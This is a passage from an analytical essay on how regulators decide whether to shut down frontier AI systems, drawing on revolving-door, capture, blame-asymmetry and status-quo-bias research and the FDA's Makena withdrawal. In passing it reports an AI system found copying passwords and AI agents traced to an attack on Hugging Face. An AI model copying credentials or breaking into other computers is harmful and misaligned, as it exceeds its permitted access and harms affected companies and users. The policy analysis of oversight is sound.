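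Examiners might still have favored a firm for an innocent reason, such as a good working relationship that later led to a job, so Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at other firms an examiner might have hoped to join. Grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the same postal area as the eventual employer, and the effects were strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left also favored firms near their old universities, while those who stayed at the office did not. The patents granted to future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests the inventions were weaker. Tabakovic and Wollmann emphasize that none of this requires an explicit bargain. They do not recommend banning such moves, because a ban could keep talented people away and the prospect of a job may make examiners work harder.

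SEC lawyers seem to behave differently. deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 of them, who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. In cases with damages, the lawyers who left for law firms had won larger amounts. The difference was clearest for those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of this specialization, rather than the median, was associated with 28% higher damages and a higher likelihood of criminal proceedings (6.8%) and of charges against the chief executive (7.4%).

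There were also signs of leniency. Some enforcement outcomes were weaker when SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to the agency's senior officials, or when their new firm already employed many SEC alumni. Connections may have been more valuable in those jobs.

A more serious limitation is that deHaan and colleagues could only study cases the SEC had decided to bring. The SEC doesn't publish the investigations it drops, and a lawyer could help a firm most by never charging its client. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made a similar point in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found that current and former SEC employees were in contact long before cases reached litigation. deHaan and colleagues checked for this problem indirectly by looking at cases with heavy press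 coverage, which the SEC could hardly avoid bringing, and found no sign that lawyers went easier in the charges they chose. But a shutdown order is more like the decision to bring a case than the size of the damages, so the study has the least evidence on the kind of decision most relevant to an AI regulator.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for US bank regulators. More of these officials left for the private sector in times and places of heavy enforcement, whereas fewer should have left if they earned private jobs by being lenient. This fits an account in which banks pay for knowledge of the rules, and in which officials may have a reason to prefer complicated rules to lax ones. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi call the test "admittedly naïve", since totals for whole states and years could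 conceal many individual favors.

Their figures also show a separate problem for regulators, which is keeping staff. About 88% of those who started in bank regulation in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Better-educated staff left sooner, and departures rose when the economy was strong. An AI regulator would be hiring and losing people during an industry boom. Losing its best engineers would make it worse at recognizing danger, even if everyone who remained had the right threshold.

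The findings differ partly because the jobs differ. Patent examiners make many decisions that hardly anyone reviews, and they gain no reputation by rejecting an application. SEC trial lawyers work in public, against the people who might later hire them. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), a review of other research, concludes that the revolving door can be more desirable at one agency than at another. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) judged the research on SEC staff to that point inconclusive.

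An order to shut down a frontier AI system would be as public as any SEC case, which favors the human capital account. But before any order, officials would decide whether to ask for another test, how to word a finding, and whether to tell a superior about it, and they could make those choices as privately as an examiner grants a patent. An SEC lawyer who wins large damages hurts a law firm's client and probably creates more work for law firms, whereas an AI official who shuts a system down hurts a potential employer, and there are only a few frontier developers. The reward for toughness is therefore likely to be smaller in AI than in securities law, unless a rival developer is hiring.

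### Two supervisors for the same bank

Regulators are usually hard to compare because they oversee different firms, but banking allows an unusually clean comparison. State-chartered banks in the United States have both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). After a 1994 law, the two took turns examining the same bank, every 12 months or every 18 for smaller banks. Supervisors rate the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble), and a poor rating can raise its insurance costs and block a merger. Because the turns follow a set schedule, a bank cannot arrange to see the gentler examiner in a bad year.

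In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) used this rotation to compare federal and state supervisors applying identical rules to the same banks. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. In the paper's 2013 draft, which covers examinations from 1996 to 2010, federal supervisors made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. The difference was largest in the rating of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. State supervisors then reversed part of the effect by upgrading banks more often.

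The revolving door does not seem to explain why state bank supervisors are more lenient than federal ones. Lucca and colleagues note that state supervisors who gave harsher ratings were more likely to move to the private sector. Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors gave more weight to the local economy and had fewer staff and less money. They were especially lenient where unemployment was high. A state supervisor who restricts a bank sees local businesses lose their loans, and so feels the harm of a mistaken restriction more than a federal supervisor does. This raises the state supervisor's threshold for acting, even without improper influence. Concern for the local economy is partly legitimate, but states with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures and lower repayment of government assistance.

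According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, state regulators objected to some of the study's data and complained that two of its four authors worked in the Federal Reserve system, one of the tougher supervisors. The authors' employers can't have set the rotation schedule, so it is hard to attribute the main result to the authors' sympathies. But the rotation shows only that the supervisors differ, not which of them was right. Weak local economies could also have produced both lenient supervisors and failing banks. And because only banks rated 1 or 2 take part in the rotation, the study covers first warnings to healthy banks, which are much smaller decisions than closures.

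Even so, this is the best evidence that a verdict depends on who the regulator is, even when the rules and the firm are the same. It suggests that AI regulators are unlikely to share one threshold for a shutdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in California, and their employees pay taxes there. A Californian official deciding on a shutdown would be in a similar position to a state bank supervisor. A federal official would give those jobs less weight, and an official in a country with no frontier developer would give them less still, although that country's hospitals might depend on the system just as much.

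Firms may also choose their regulator. The 2013 draft describes how Countrywide, a large US mortgage lender, moved to a different federal regulator in 2007 after its existing ones began examining its property appraisals more closely. AI developers could move between states or countries for similar reasons. They would rarely need to move, because a regulator that wants to keep them may raise its threshold when they threaten to leave.

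### Capture in AI governance

Research on capture in AI is newer and relies mostly on interviews and news reports. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, research groups and advocacy organizations. They approached no one who worked for a company that builds general-purpose AI models. The experts said that companies influence policy through agenda-setting (15 interviews), direct advocacy (13), influence over academic research (10) and control over information (9). The revolving door was not among the six most common answers.

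Most of the experts interviewed worried that regulatory capture would produce weak regulation or none, which in a shutdown decision would be a bias toward keeping the system running. Most also thought that companies had not yet captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Interviews can't measure how strong an influence is, and the United States had very little AI regulation to capture in early 2024.

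In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, presented in June 2026, Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a much darker view and call for governments and the public to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Reporters write more about conflicts than about uneventful oversight, so the count indicates which tactics get into the news, not how often regulators give way. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. They also recorded the arguments that companies and officials used to justify it, and "national interest" was among the most frequent. An official who believes the country must stay ahead of its rivals in AI may hesitate over a shutdown even if no lobbyist has spoken to them.

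People have moved between governments and AI companies. Birhane and colleagues cite Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder and adviser at the French developer Mistral. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who founded Britain's equivalent institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025.

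People also move between government and AI companies by way of think tanks. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing California's frontier AI law, lists where its contributors have gone since working on it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, is now at Anthropic. Michael Chen went from Oxford to California's Office of Emergency Services. Ball, who was on the report's advisory group, is now at OpenAI. He had earlier worked in the White House science office, which he joined after co-writing *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025).

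None of these moves shows that anyone favored a future employer. There are too few of them to compare decisions as Tabakovic and Wollmann did, and most of these people never had the power to shut anything down. The moves do show that the pool of experts is small enough for the same people to advise on the rules and then work for the companies that must follow them. Keeping industry experts out of government would not obviously help. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the government's "dearth of technical expertise" in AI, and a regulator staffed by people who have never worked with a frontier model would depend even more on what developers told it.

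California's law leaves regulators partly dependent on developers for information. Singer and colleagues describe an approach that lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. If the state checks those claims, a developer that reports a 4% danger as 0.5% could be caught. If it lacks the staff to check, officials are left applying a sound threshold to the company's unverified number.

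Government testing institutes depend on companies more directly. Britain's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began testing frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers, with no legal power to demand access to a model or to stop one. An institute in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with developers. If it publishes a harsh finding or urges a shutdown on weak evidence, the developer may give it less time with the next model or less access to it.

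A government institute that needs a developer's consent to test its models may lose access if it raises a false alarm, but it risks little by staying silent. This encourages leniency without guaranteeing it, because the developer also has reasons to allow testing. Refusing a government tester would look like hiding a problem, and a favorable test result helps sell the product. If the institute had a legal right of access, it could report a 2% chance of danger without worrying about losing access to the next model.

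### Influence in favor of a shutdown

Capture can also make a regulator quicker to stop an AI system. In Stigler's classic account, established firms want strict rules because the rules keep newcomers out. A developer with a large safety budget might welcome a regulator's decision to stop a cheaper competitor. Rivals are also among the few outsiders who understand frontier systems well enough to find their faults, so a rival's warning may be both self-interested and correct. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models, played a part in the June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's models.

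An official who feels a tenth of both losses stops a system once the chance that it is dangerous reaches 1%. If thanks from a competitor or a minister offset half of the official's loss from a false shutdown, that loss falls from 0.1 units to 0.05, and the threshold falls to 0.5%. The official will then stop some systems that everyone would be better off keeping.

When regulators shut down a system because of a fault in one company's training, its competitors gain customers. But if the order rests on a capability that every leading model has or soon will have, the competitors' own systems may be shut down next. Competitors are therefore likely to press for a shutdown only when they can present the problem as specific to the other company.

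Pressure from politicians is less predictable than pressure from industry. A regulator that wants to please politicians could set a shutdown threshold of 0.5% risk for a developer out of favor and 10% for a friendly one. Its average threshold might look reasonable while its decisions had little to do with danger. Even if a developer and its opponents lobby equally hard, their influence does not reliably cancel out, because the direction of the error depends on who has the official's attention that week.

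### The political case against a central regulator

Ball uses these possibilities to argue against giving one government agency authority over frontier AI. He draws on public choice economics, which studies officials, lobbyists and politicians as people with interests of their own. He expects the regulated firms to capture the agency, as usually happens, but does not consider this the main problem, noting that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors.

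Ball worries more about pressure on a regulator from groups outside the AI industry. Advanced AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and media companies, who together make up some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics. Any of them could try to slow the technology down by lobbying a central regulator. They might, for example, demand that a licensed professional review every AI output that competes with their work. Ball thinks that elected legislatures should settle such conflicts openly, and that an agency would present its decisions about them as technical judgments. He also doubts that an agency would get enough funding or adopt new technology fast enough. He proposes instead that government authorize several competing private bodies to certify developers. Developers who chose to join would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of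 their models.

Ball published this argument in 2025, before he worked for OpenAI, so his later job is a poor reason to dismiss it. Much of it is plausible, since a general AI agency with power over prices, professions and products would attract every lobby he names.

This argument is much weaker against a regulator that can only order an emergency shutdown, because a narrower power is less useful to groups with other goals. A bar association that wants lawyers to review AI contracts gains little from having a model switched off for three weeks, particularly if its members use the model themselves. A law could also require the agency to state the danger it relied on, which would make it harder to stop a system as a favor to a profession. Ball concedes that almost any regulation of almost any technology carries political risks of this kind.

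Private certifiers competing for clients would have a similar problem. If developers can choose their certifier, strict certifiers will lose clients to lenient ones, just as Countrywide was able to leave regulators who asked awkward questions. Ball anticipates this race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it, with government overseeing the certifiers. But the government overseer would have to notice when a certifier has become too lenient, and the same companies would have the same reasons to influence it. The protection from lawsuits also reduces the share of harm a developer would pay for. For harm from customers' misuse, this raises the developer's own threshold for shutting a system down, so the certifier would have to be stricter just to compensate.

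Ball also compares a regulator with an ideal decision-maker. If no outside body can order a shutdown, the developer decides, and it already has all the interests that a captured regulator would absorb only in part. On Peltzman's model, even a badly captured agency keeps some concern for the voters who could be harmed. Officials would be more reluctant than the developer to shut a system down only if they had their own reasons to keep it running, such as a government's reliance on it for defense, or if they would suffer even less from a disaster than the developer would.

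## Blame for errors that can be seen and errors that cannot

Even an official with no ties to the industry has a reputation to protect, and visible mistakes damage it most. Blame asymmetry is the difference between the blame a decision-maker faces for a visible error and for an invisible one. Most writing on it concerns drug regulators, who supposedly become too cautious because approving a bad drug creates visible victims and refusing a good one doesn't. If the same were true of AI, an outside regulator would stop systems too readily. But an AI regulator would often have to decide about a system that millions of people already use, and the asymmetry can then favor keeping it running.

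### The case that drug regulators are too cautious

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article from the free-market education foundation FEE, argues that the agency suffers more for approving a bad drug than for refusing a good one. Newspapers can name some of the people a bad drug killed. The families of people who die for lack of a good drug rarely know that a treatment would have saved them, so these deaths form an "invisible graveyard". The Mercatus Center, a research group with similar politics, also blames the FDA's caution on fear of criticism.

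The argument is old. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman, who later developed the 1976 model of capture, studied a 1962 law that required companies to prove that new drugs work. He concluded that patients lost more from the drugs that never reached them than they gained by avoiding useless ones. A 1977 Cato Institute essay describes two schools of critics, one that thought the FDA approved drugs too readily and one that thought it rejected them too readily, and concedes that there is no obvious way to decide who is right.

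Carpenter and Ezell (2024) compare drug regulation with AI regulation in *An FDA for AI?* and expect a regulator with power over approval to set a higher bar for launching a product than the firm would. This fits the classic claim but doesn't prove that the regulator's bar is too high, because the firm's may be too low.

Drug trials normally allow a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass by luck. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) estimated what chance would do patients the least harm overall, given how serious each disease is. Their estimate was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, so the usual standard is about ten times too strict, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, so the usual standard is too lax.

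In an earlier version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain where the difference comes from. They scored the severity of each disease between 0 and 1, using US figures on deaths and disability. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, while the side effects of a useless drug scored 0.07 whatever the disease. A patient with pancreatic cancer therefore loses about ten times as much by missing a good drug as by taking a useless one. A patient with prostate cancer loses slightly less by missing a good drug than by taking a useless one. Of the 25 diseases studied, the 2.5% standard was too strict for 20 and too lax for five, including diabetes and breast cancer.

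These percentages give the chance that a useless drug will pass its trial, not the chance that a particular drug is useless, so they are not shutdown thresholds. The results also depend on strong assumptions, including that half of all drugs entering these trials work and that all useless drugs have equally bad side effects. Still, the results support part of the classic claim, since the standard was too strict for most of the diseases.

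However, blame may not explain this pattern. An agency that feared only visible victims would have no reason to be lax about diabetes drugs. The pattern looks more like the result of applying a single rule to very different diseases. Montazerhodjat and Lo say that trial designers took the usual numbers from other industries, particularly manufacturing.

People harmed by a refusal can also become visible. In the 1980s and 1990s, AIDS patients and their supporters demanded faster access to new drugs. *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* reports that several scholars credit patient groups with changing how the United States regulates drugs, and it quotes a description of the earlier FDA as "protecting people to death". These patients knew which treatments they were waiting for and could tell reporters how the delay was harming them. After that, officials could expect blame for refusing a drug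 as well as for approving one.

### Taking away something people already use

An agency faces blame from different people when it refuses a drug than when it withdraws one. When the FDA refuses a drug, few people outside the trials have taken it, so most of those it would have helped don't know that it would have. After approval, patients know they are taking the drug and have an opinion about whether it works. If the FDA then withdraws it, they know when they lost it and which decision was responsible. They can testify or write to a newspaper, and the company selling the drug has the money and the motive to help them.

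No one can identify the people who benefit when an agency withdraws a drug. Suppose a drug causes one stroke a year in every thousand users, and 100,000 people take it. Withdrawing it prevents about a hundred strokes a year, but no user can know they would have had one. So even a correct withdrawal angers users and leaves hardly any of them grateful to the agency.

The agency may also escape blame for leaving the drug on sale. Strokes are common, so a patient's family may never suspect the drug. Statisticians might detect the extra strokes years later, when different officials may be in charge. If the drug caused a rare and striking injury, doctors would probably trace it to the drug quickly, and the agency would be blamed.

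| Mistake | Who suffers | Can others identify them? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a good drug | Patients who never receive it | Rarely, unless they organize |
| Approving a bad drug | New users | Yes, if the injury is distinctive |
| Withdrawing a good drug | Current users | Yes, immediately |
| Leaving a bad drug on sale | Current and future users | Only if someone traces the injury to the drug |

The classic claim compares the mistakes in the first two rows, where wrongly letting a product through is usually the more visible mistake. In the last two rows, wrongly removing a product is usually more visible. An agency that wanted only to avoid blame could therefore be too slow both to approve drugs and to withdraw them.

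### Twelve years of Makena

The FDA approved Makena, an injection of a synthetic hormone, on 3 February 2011 to reduce the risk of premature birth in women who had already given birth prematurely and were pregnant with a single baby. The agency used its accelerated pathway, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence if it then runs another trial to confirm the benefit. The first trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks, but it had not shown that fewer babies died or fell ill (Witten, 2023, *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*).

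The confirmatory trial enrolled 1,708 women, almost four times as many as the first. It found no improvement in babies' health and no reduction in premature births, a result BioPharma Dive dates to 2019. On 5 October 2020, the FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing approval. The company asked for a hearing nine days later, and the agency agreed to one in August 2021. After more than a year of preparation, including disputes over documents, the hearing took place from 17 to 19 October 2022.

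Covis Pharma, which acquired the drug during the dispute, argued that a real effect would have been hard to detect in the confirmatory trial because most of the women studied lived outside the United States and were at lower risk. The company picked out 87 higher-risk women in whom the drug seemed to help, and offered to restrict sales to similar patients while it ran another trial. It said a withdrawal would leave women without an approved treatment, particularly in minority communities, where premature birth is more common. Some women might turn to pharmacies that mix the hormone themselves under looser manufacturing rules. The company also named two other drugs, Proamatine and Iressa, that the FDA had left on sale after their confirmatory trials failed.

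The drug center replied that neither trial had shown a larger effect in Black women or other higher-risk groups. The 87 women were about 5% of the trial, and even Covis described its analysis of them as a source of hypotheses. Makena also had known risks, including blood clots and allergic reactions. Another study had raised the possibility of cancer in children exposed to the hormone before birth, although its evidence was uncertain. The drug center saw no demonstrated benefit to justify these risks. It added that an ineffective drug on the market could discourage companies from developing one that worked.

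The independent advisers voted 15–0 that the trial had not confirmed that Makena benefited babies. They voted 13–1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show that it prevented premature birth, and 14–1 against leaving the drug on sale during another trial. Several stressed that nobody had proved the drug useless. One said they were "back to square zero", but also that "nobody needs a drug that doesn't work".

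The public session shows the difference between visible and invisible victims. Some patients confidently described the good they believed Makena had done them. A woman who took it and carried her baby to term would naturally credit the drug, but in the confirmatory trial the women who received a placebo did about as well. Another speaker described a blood-vessel growth in infancy and wondered whether a hormone had caused it. Unlike the patients who credited Makena, she didn't know whether she had been exposed to such a drug, since any exposure would have been in the womb.

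Witten, who presided over the hearing, recommended withdrawal in January 2023. In March, Covis agreed to withdraw Makena voluntarily but asked for time to use up its stock and let patients finish treatment. Pink Sheet's *Makena* reports that the drug center preferred a formal order, because Covis was offering to withdraw the drug only "at some point in the future" and an order would remove the generic versions at the same time. The agency's leaders agreed with the center. Makena and eight generic applications lost their approval on 6 April 2023 (FDA, 2023).

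The FDA withdrew Makena two and a half years after proposing to do so (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*) and more than four years after the trial failed (Citeline, *Makena Enforcement Discretion, Compounding Still In Limbo Post Long-Awaited Withdrawal*). Fear of complaints could explain the delay, but so could the law, which gave the company a right to ask for a hearing and contest the evidence. The hearing can't explain the year and a half or more between the failed trial and the proposal, although the agency needed some of that time to study the results. Officials may also have been reluctant to undo the agency's own approval.

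The FDA could also be blamed for leaving Makena on sale. One adviser said that doing so after such a trial would "reflect very poorly on the FDA". The protest was also smaller than it might have been, because use of the drug had fallen by 45% since the trial was published. The near-unanimous panel let the agency's leaders share the responsibility. All three conditions would make a withdrawal easier, and a popular AI system with a disputed fault might meet none of them.

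Makena was probably much less dangerous than the frontier system in the running example. The main complaint was that it didn't work, and another year on the market did modest harm. A regulator that spent four years on Makena might act much faster if testers thought a system could cause a catastrophe. But danger would still be hard to prove, and the system would still have users.

### Regulators who want to avoid complaints

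The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. This helps explain why withdrawing a system is harder than refusing one, since withdrawal takes away something people already have, while refusal only denies them a gain. Weaver also described how politicians escape blame, for instance by keeping an awkward choice off the agenda or passing it to someone else. An AI regulator could do the same by ordering more tests or waiting for a committee.

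Weaver wrote mainly about elected politicians. Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, studied appointed regulators who want to serve the public but also dislike criticism. A "squawk" is the complaint a firm makes when a regulator treats it harshly. The theory differs from capture because the regulator is trying to avoid embarrassment, not to get a job or money from the firm.

In the model, a regulator must choose between a tough decision and a generous one. The tough decision is right if the firm's costs have fallen, and the generous one is right if they have risen. The regulator gets an imperfect signal about the costs, which is more accurate for more able regulators. The firm knows its own costs, and it complains publicly if a tough decision was wrong but stays silent about generous ones. Future employers or colleagues then judge the regulator's ability from what they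 have seen.

Suppose an able regulator reads the signal correctly 90% of the time, a less able one does so 60% of the time, and the two types are equally common. If both follow their signals, observers who see a generous decision still put the chance that the regulator is able at 50%. If a tough decision turns out to be right, they raise that estimate to 60%, because 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If it turns out to be wrong, they lower the estimate to 20%, because 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2.

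The less able regulator now receives a signal that favors a tough decision. That decision would be right 60% of the time, so the regulator's expected reputation is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%. A generous decision leaves it at 50%. The able regulator can expect 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56% from being tough, so it has no reputational reason to avoid a tough decision. If reputation matters enough compared with the satisfaction of doing the job well, the less able regulator will sometimes be generous even when the evidence favors toughness.

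Leaver's 2007 working paper tests this theory against capture with data on American electricity companies and the state commissions that regulate their prices. Longer terms of office give a firm more time to build a corrupt relationship with commissioners, so capture predicts fewer price reviews when costs fall. But commissioners with longer terms also think less about their next job, so the squawk theory predicts more reviews. In the data, moving from five-year to six-year terms raised the probability of a review in a given year by about 12 percentage points when costs were at their lowest, as the squawk theory predicts, and had no effect when costs were at their highest. An extra year in the term was also associated with household bills about $20 a year lower.

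Price reviews are very different from emergency shutdowns, and term length is only an indirect measure of how much officials care about their reputations. States with longer terms may also differ in other ways, although the study adjusted for this statistically. The study is more useful for explaining how an honest regulator could become lenient. An AI developer would similarly know more than the regulator about whether an order was justified, and it would have a strong incentive to publicize a mistaken shutdown but no incentive to publicize a danger that both had missed.

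In the same model, less able regulators become too tough if the informed party complains only about generous decisions. A campaign group that objected only to leniency could therefore make the regulator stop systems too often. Leaver expects the bias to shrink as more informed groups take part, so independent testers who could examine a frontier system and publicly criticize a failure to stop it would offset some of the developer's influence.

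### The regulator's threshold

Blame can go into the shutdown threshold like any other loss. Suppose that a false shutdown brings a regulator 1 unit of blame, mostly from users and the developer. A missed shutdown brings 50 units, but only if people pin the disaster on the regulator. If they do so with probability 0.2, the regulator expects 0.2 × 50 = 10 units of blame, and it stops the system when

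p > 1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 9%.

This regulator leaves a system running when it has a 5% probability of being dangerous, although society's threshold for shutting it down is 1%. The result changes if others are more likely to hold the regulator responsible, or if fewer users protest.

| Circumstances | Blame for a false shutdown | Expected blame for a missed one | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many protesting users, disaster hard to pin on the regulator (0.2) | 1 | 10 | 9% |
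| Many protesting users, disaster easy to pin on the regulator (0.8) | 1 | 40 | 2.4% |
| Few protesting users, disaster easy to pin on the regulator (0.8) | 0.1 | 40 | 0.25% |
| Few protesting users, disaster hard to pin on the regulator (0.2) | 0.1 | 10 | 1% |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured blame in this way for an AI regulator. In this example, the regulator is biased toward running the system when there are many protesters, but is stricter than society should want when there are few protesters and it is likely to be held responsible. In the last row the two effects almost cancel, so a regulator that considers only its own reputation happens to set roughly the right threshold.

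The 50 is smaller than society's 99 because blame doesn't keep growing in proportion to harm. An official can lose a job only once, whether a disaster kills a thousand people or a million. This resembles the developer's limited ability to pay for a catastrophe, and it makes blame a weak deterrent against the largest dangers. Officials who also care about the public for its own sake would have a threshold closer to 1% in each of the biased cases.

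The illustrative developer had a threshold of about 17%, higher than any in the table. The regulator would be just as reluctant to shut the system down if its chance of being held responsible fell to about one in ten, since 1/(1 + 5) is also about 17%, and more reluctant if the chance fell further. So the comparison depends heavily on whether anyone would trace a disaster back to the regulator's decision.

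### What people would see if an AI system were stopped or left running

People would notice the shutdown of a widely used AI system within minutes. A hospital that relied on it to sort patient records could report delays that afternoon, and the developer could announce how many customers had lost the service, as Anthropic did when it objected to the June 2026 order. The officials responsible would face these complaints while still in their jobs, whereas the disaster they feared might have been years away.

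The public would not see the harm that the shutdown prevented. Testers can keep studying an AI system in isolation after its withdrawal, whereas further trials of a withdrawn drug would expose patients to it. They might reproduce the password copying, find its cause, and show that the shutdown was justified. But they might also fail to reproduce it, and the developer would then present the order as a false alarm. Most correct orders at a 2% probability of danger would look like false alarms.

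If a dangerous system stays on, some of the harms it causes are easier to see than others. A break-in to another company's computers leaves records, and investigators traced the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents. Mistakes an AI system makes in patient records might hurt people months later, in hospitals that had no reason to suspect the software. If someone used a system to help design a weapon, investigators might never learn whether an AI system had helped, or which one.

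Carpenter and Ezell explain that regulators can trace drug injuries fairly well because they usually know which injuries to look for, such as liver damage, and trials produce enough cases for statisticians to estimate the risk. This may not be possible for frontier AI, because the possible harms are much less certain and can spread, and many actors help build and use a system. That uncertainty makes a regulator's mistakes easier to excuse, since an official who left a system on could say the danger was unforeseeable.

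Written warnings remove this excuse. If the testers' report on the password copying had reached the regulator before a disaster, journalists and legislators would find it, and the regulator's chance of being held responsible might be closer to 0.8 than 0.2. Reports could make a regulator more willing to act. But officials could also be tempted not to ask for reports, because failing to act is easier to defend if nobody warned you.

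Few people depend on a system before its public release. A regulator that expected blame for a later disaster would be closer to the 0.25% threshold when deciding whether to allow the release, and might hold back some systems that were safe enough. Once the same system had a hundred million users, the regulator might require a 2.4% or 9% probability of danger before withdrawing it. Part of this increase would be justified, but users' dependence raised society's own threshold only to about 2.9% in the earlier example, so a regulator with a 9% threshold would be much too reluctant to withdraw the system.

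Developers could take advantage of this by releasing a system quickly and widely, which would make it politically harder to remove. They could do so without intending to, because rapid growth is good business anyway. A regulator that planned to approve systems generously and withdraw the dangerous ones later would be relying on withdrawal, the decision where fear of blame is most likely to make it hesitate.

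### Whether developers face the same asymmetry

A developer also gets complaints from its customers when it stops a safe system, and no thanks from the people protected by a correct shutdown. But it is easier to blame for a disaster because its name is on the product. If the public held the developer responsible with probability 0.95 and the other numbers stayed the same, its threshold based on blame alone would be 1/(1 + 47.5), or about 2.1%, compared with 9% for a regulator that expects to escape notice. The developer's 17% threshold in the earlier example came from its finances.

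Drug companies have another reason to be careful. Carpenter and Ezell point out that these companies earn most from their newest products, so they want a good reputation with the regulator that must approve their next drug. Frontier developers also earn most of their money from recent models, so a regulator with the power to approve new models could make them less willing to hide a danger in an old one.

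Developers can also control what outsiders see. A company can replace a faulty model overnight and call the change an upgrade, so most users never learn that the old one was shut down. This makes stopping early easier for a developer than for a regulator, which would normally have to announce an order and defend it. But a company can keep a faulty system running without outsiders learning that its testers found a problem.

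A developer and a regulator can each use the other to escape blame. The developer might welcome an order, because it could tell customers the government had left it no choice. The regulator might prefer a voluntary withdrawal, which would spare it a public fight. Before Makena, drugmakers whose early approvals had not held up always withdrew the drugs themselves once the FDA made clear that it intended to order their removal, according to Fortune (2023). This suggests that a credible threat can move a company without a formal order. The threat works less well if the company expects the regulator to be afraid of the company's customers. Covis agreed to withdraw Makena only in March 2023, after the advisers had voted and the presiding officer had recommended removal, and even then it wanted to sell its remaining stock.

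## Attachment to the present state and to one's own earlier approval

Besides fearing complaints, the FDA may have been slow to withdraw Makena because the drug was already in use, or because the agency itself had approved it. Status-quo bias is a preference for the present state of things because it is the present state. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it. Neither depends on lobbying, customer complaints or a share price, so both could affect regulators as well as developers. But a developer always has an earlier decision to defend, because it built and launched the system, whereas a regulator may have approved the system, reviewed it without objecting, or never ruled on it.

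### A preference for what already exists

*Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) gave 486 students, mostly in business school, a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. Some students had to invest an inheritance of cash. Others inherited a portfolio that already had a large holding in one company, and could keep it or change it at almost no cost. Both groups chose from the same investments. Across the questionnaire, students chose most options more often when those options were the existing state. An option that half of them would have picked in a neutral choice was picked by about 59% when it was the existing state.

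Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted a simple rule to the answers. If a share n of people would choose an option from scratch, about 0.17 + 0.83n choose it when it already exists. Suppose 45% of a panel of officials would choose to run an AI system if they were deciding from scratch. Once the system is running, the rule gives 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.45, so about 54% would leave it on, which is now a majority. If 80% would have kept it off from scratch, about 66% would still shut it down. So the bias matters most in close cases. Applying students' unpaid answers to an emergency is very rough, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser had a similar reservation about their own comparison with elections.

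In another of their questions, which is closer to a regulator's work, students played a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and its farmers. They learned how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought. On average, the students gave the town 153,000 acre-feet when the predecessor had given 100,000, and 200,000 when the predecessor had given 300,000. They had not made the earlier choice, and they had plenty of figures on what the town and the farmers needed. The new head of an AI regulator might similarly take a predecessor's decision to let a system run as the starting point.

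The basic finding has held up fairly well. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans. They found the bias in choices about a budget, an investment and a college job, but not a car color. They also list sensible reasons for staying put, such as the cost of changing and uncertainty about the alternative. Samuelson and Zeckhauser still found the bias in scenarios that ruled out the cost of changing. That cost is real for an AI system, but the shutdown rule already counts it in B.

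### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

A running system stays on if nobody does anything, so an official who leaves it on may be attached to the present state or may prefer not to act, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated the two with invented cases in which the present state would change unless someone stopped it. In one, an investment manager will move a client's money into a different stock unless the client objects.

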